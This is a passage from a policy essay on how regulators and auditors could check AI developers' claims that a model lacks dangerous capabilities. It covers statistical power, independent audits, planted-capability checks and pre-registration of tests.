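Meeting the duty could be expensive. Suppose a developer wanted to show that models do not double a novice's chance of completing the three core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. If 6.6 per cent of novices completed the tasks with or without a model, the developer would need about 920 participants for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a doubling. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153. Small companies could not afford a trial of that size, though some would not need one. The Code's recitals, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allow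 a less advanced method where it can conclusively rule out a risk. For example, a developer might not need to run a laboratory trial if its model failed an easy written test.

Developers will hedge or say nothing if the required evidence is too expensive to produce. If the requirement is too weak, they will run the cheapest test that meets it. Regulators could start from the Code's elicitation rules, but they would need technical staff to decide whether a particular test met them.

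### Auditors with access to the model

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but auditors can check a developer's compliance with its own policies without retesting the model. To check a claim of absence, they would need the kind of access the Code describes. The Code requires outside evaluators for most new models that pose systemic risk. A developer is exempt if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, but it must then take the additional uncertainty into account. This exception may matter a lot while qualified testers are scarce.

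An auditor may also miss a capability that the developer missed. In the earlier example, a model that passed the careful developer's test still had a 4.1 per cent chance of having the capability. If an auditor then ran an equally strong and fully independent test and also found nothing, that chance would fall to 0.4 per cent. If the auditor instead used nearly the same prompts and tools, and caught only one in ten of the dangerous models the developer missed, the chance would fall only to 3.7 per cent.

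Auditors should plan their own tests before they see the developer's. Barrett and colleagues took a similar precaution, making individual assessments before discussing the safety case as a group. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a shared method for studying elicitation. Shared methods make audits easier to compare, but they also make auditors more likely to all miss the same thing.

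Auditors could also measure the test's detection power, which developers rarely know, by secretly training some models to have a harmless version of the skill and seeing how often the developer's test finds it. If the test found the skill in 18 of 20 such models, the auditors could be 95 per cent confident that its detection power for models of this kind was above about 72 per cent. The result would be less reliable for skills that models acquire in ordinary training, because these may be harder to bring out than planted ones.

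### Tests registered before they are run

Even a truthful null result can mislead if the developer chose it from several results. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability and the developer runs four independent tests, each with a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least one test finds nothing, and the developer could publish that result alone. If the developer had publicly registered all four tests in advance, readers would know that three results were missing.

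Registration also stops a developer from deciding what counts as success after seeing the results. The developer would state the task, the number of attempts and the score that would rule out the capability, then deposit the plan with an outside body. The plan could stay confidential until release to avoid helping attackers or leaking test questions into training data. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of verified safety cases that would let oversight bodies trace changes between versions, and this registry could also hold test plans.

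Good elicitation requires improvisation, because testers learn which prompts and tools work as they go. A rule that allowed only registered tests would therefore make testing worse. Developers should be free to add tests, as long as they report every test and say which ones they planned in advance. A developer could still run a test privately and register it only after seeing a favourable result. An auditor could catch this by comparing the registration date with the computer logs, if the developer had to keep the logs and hand them over.
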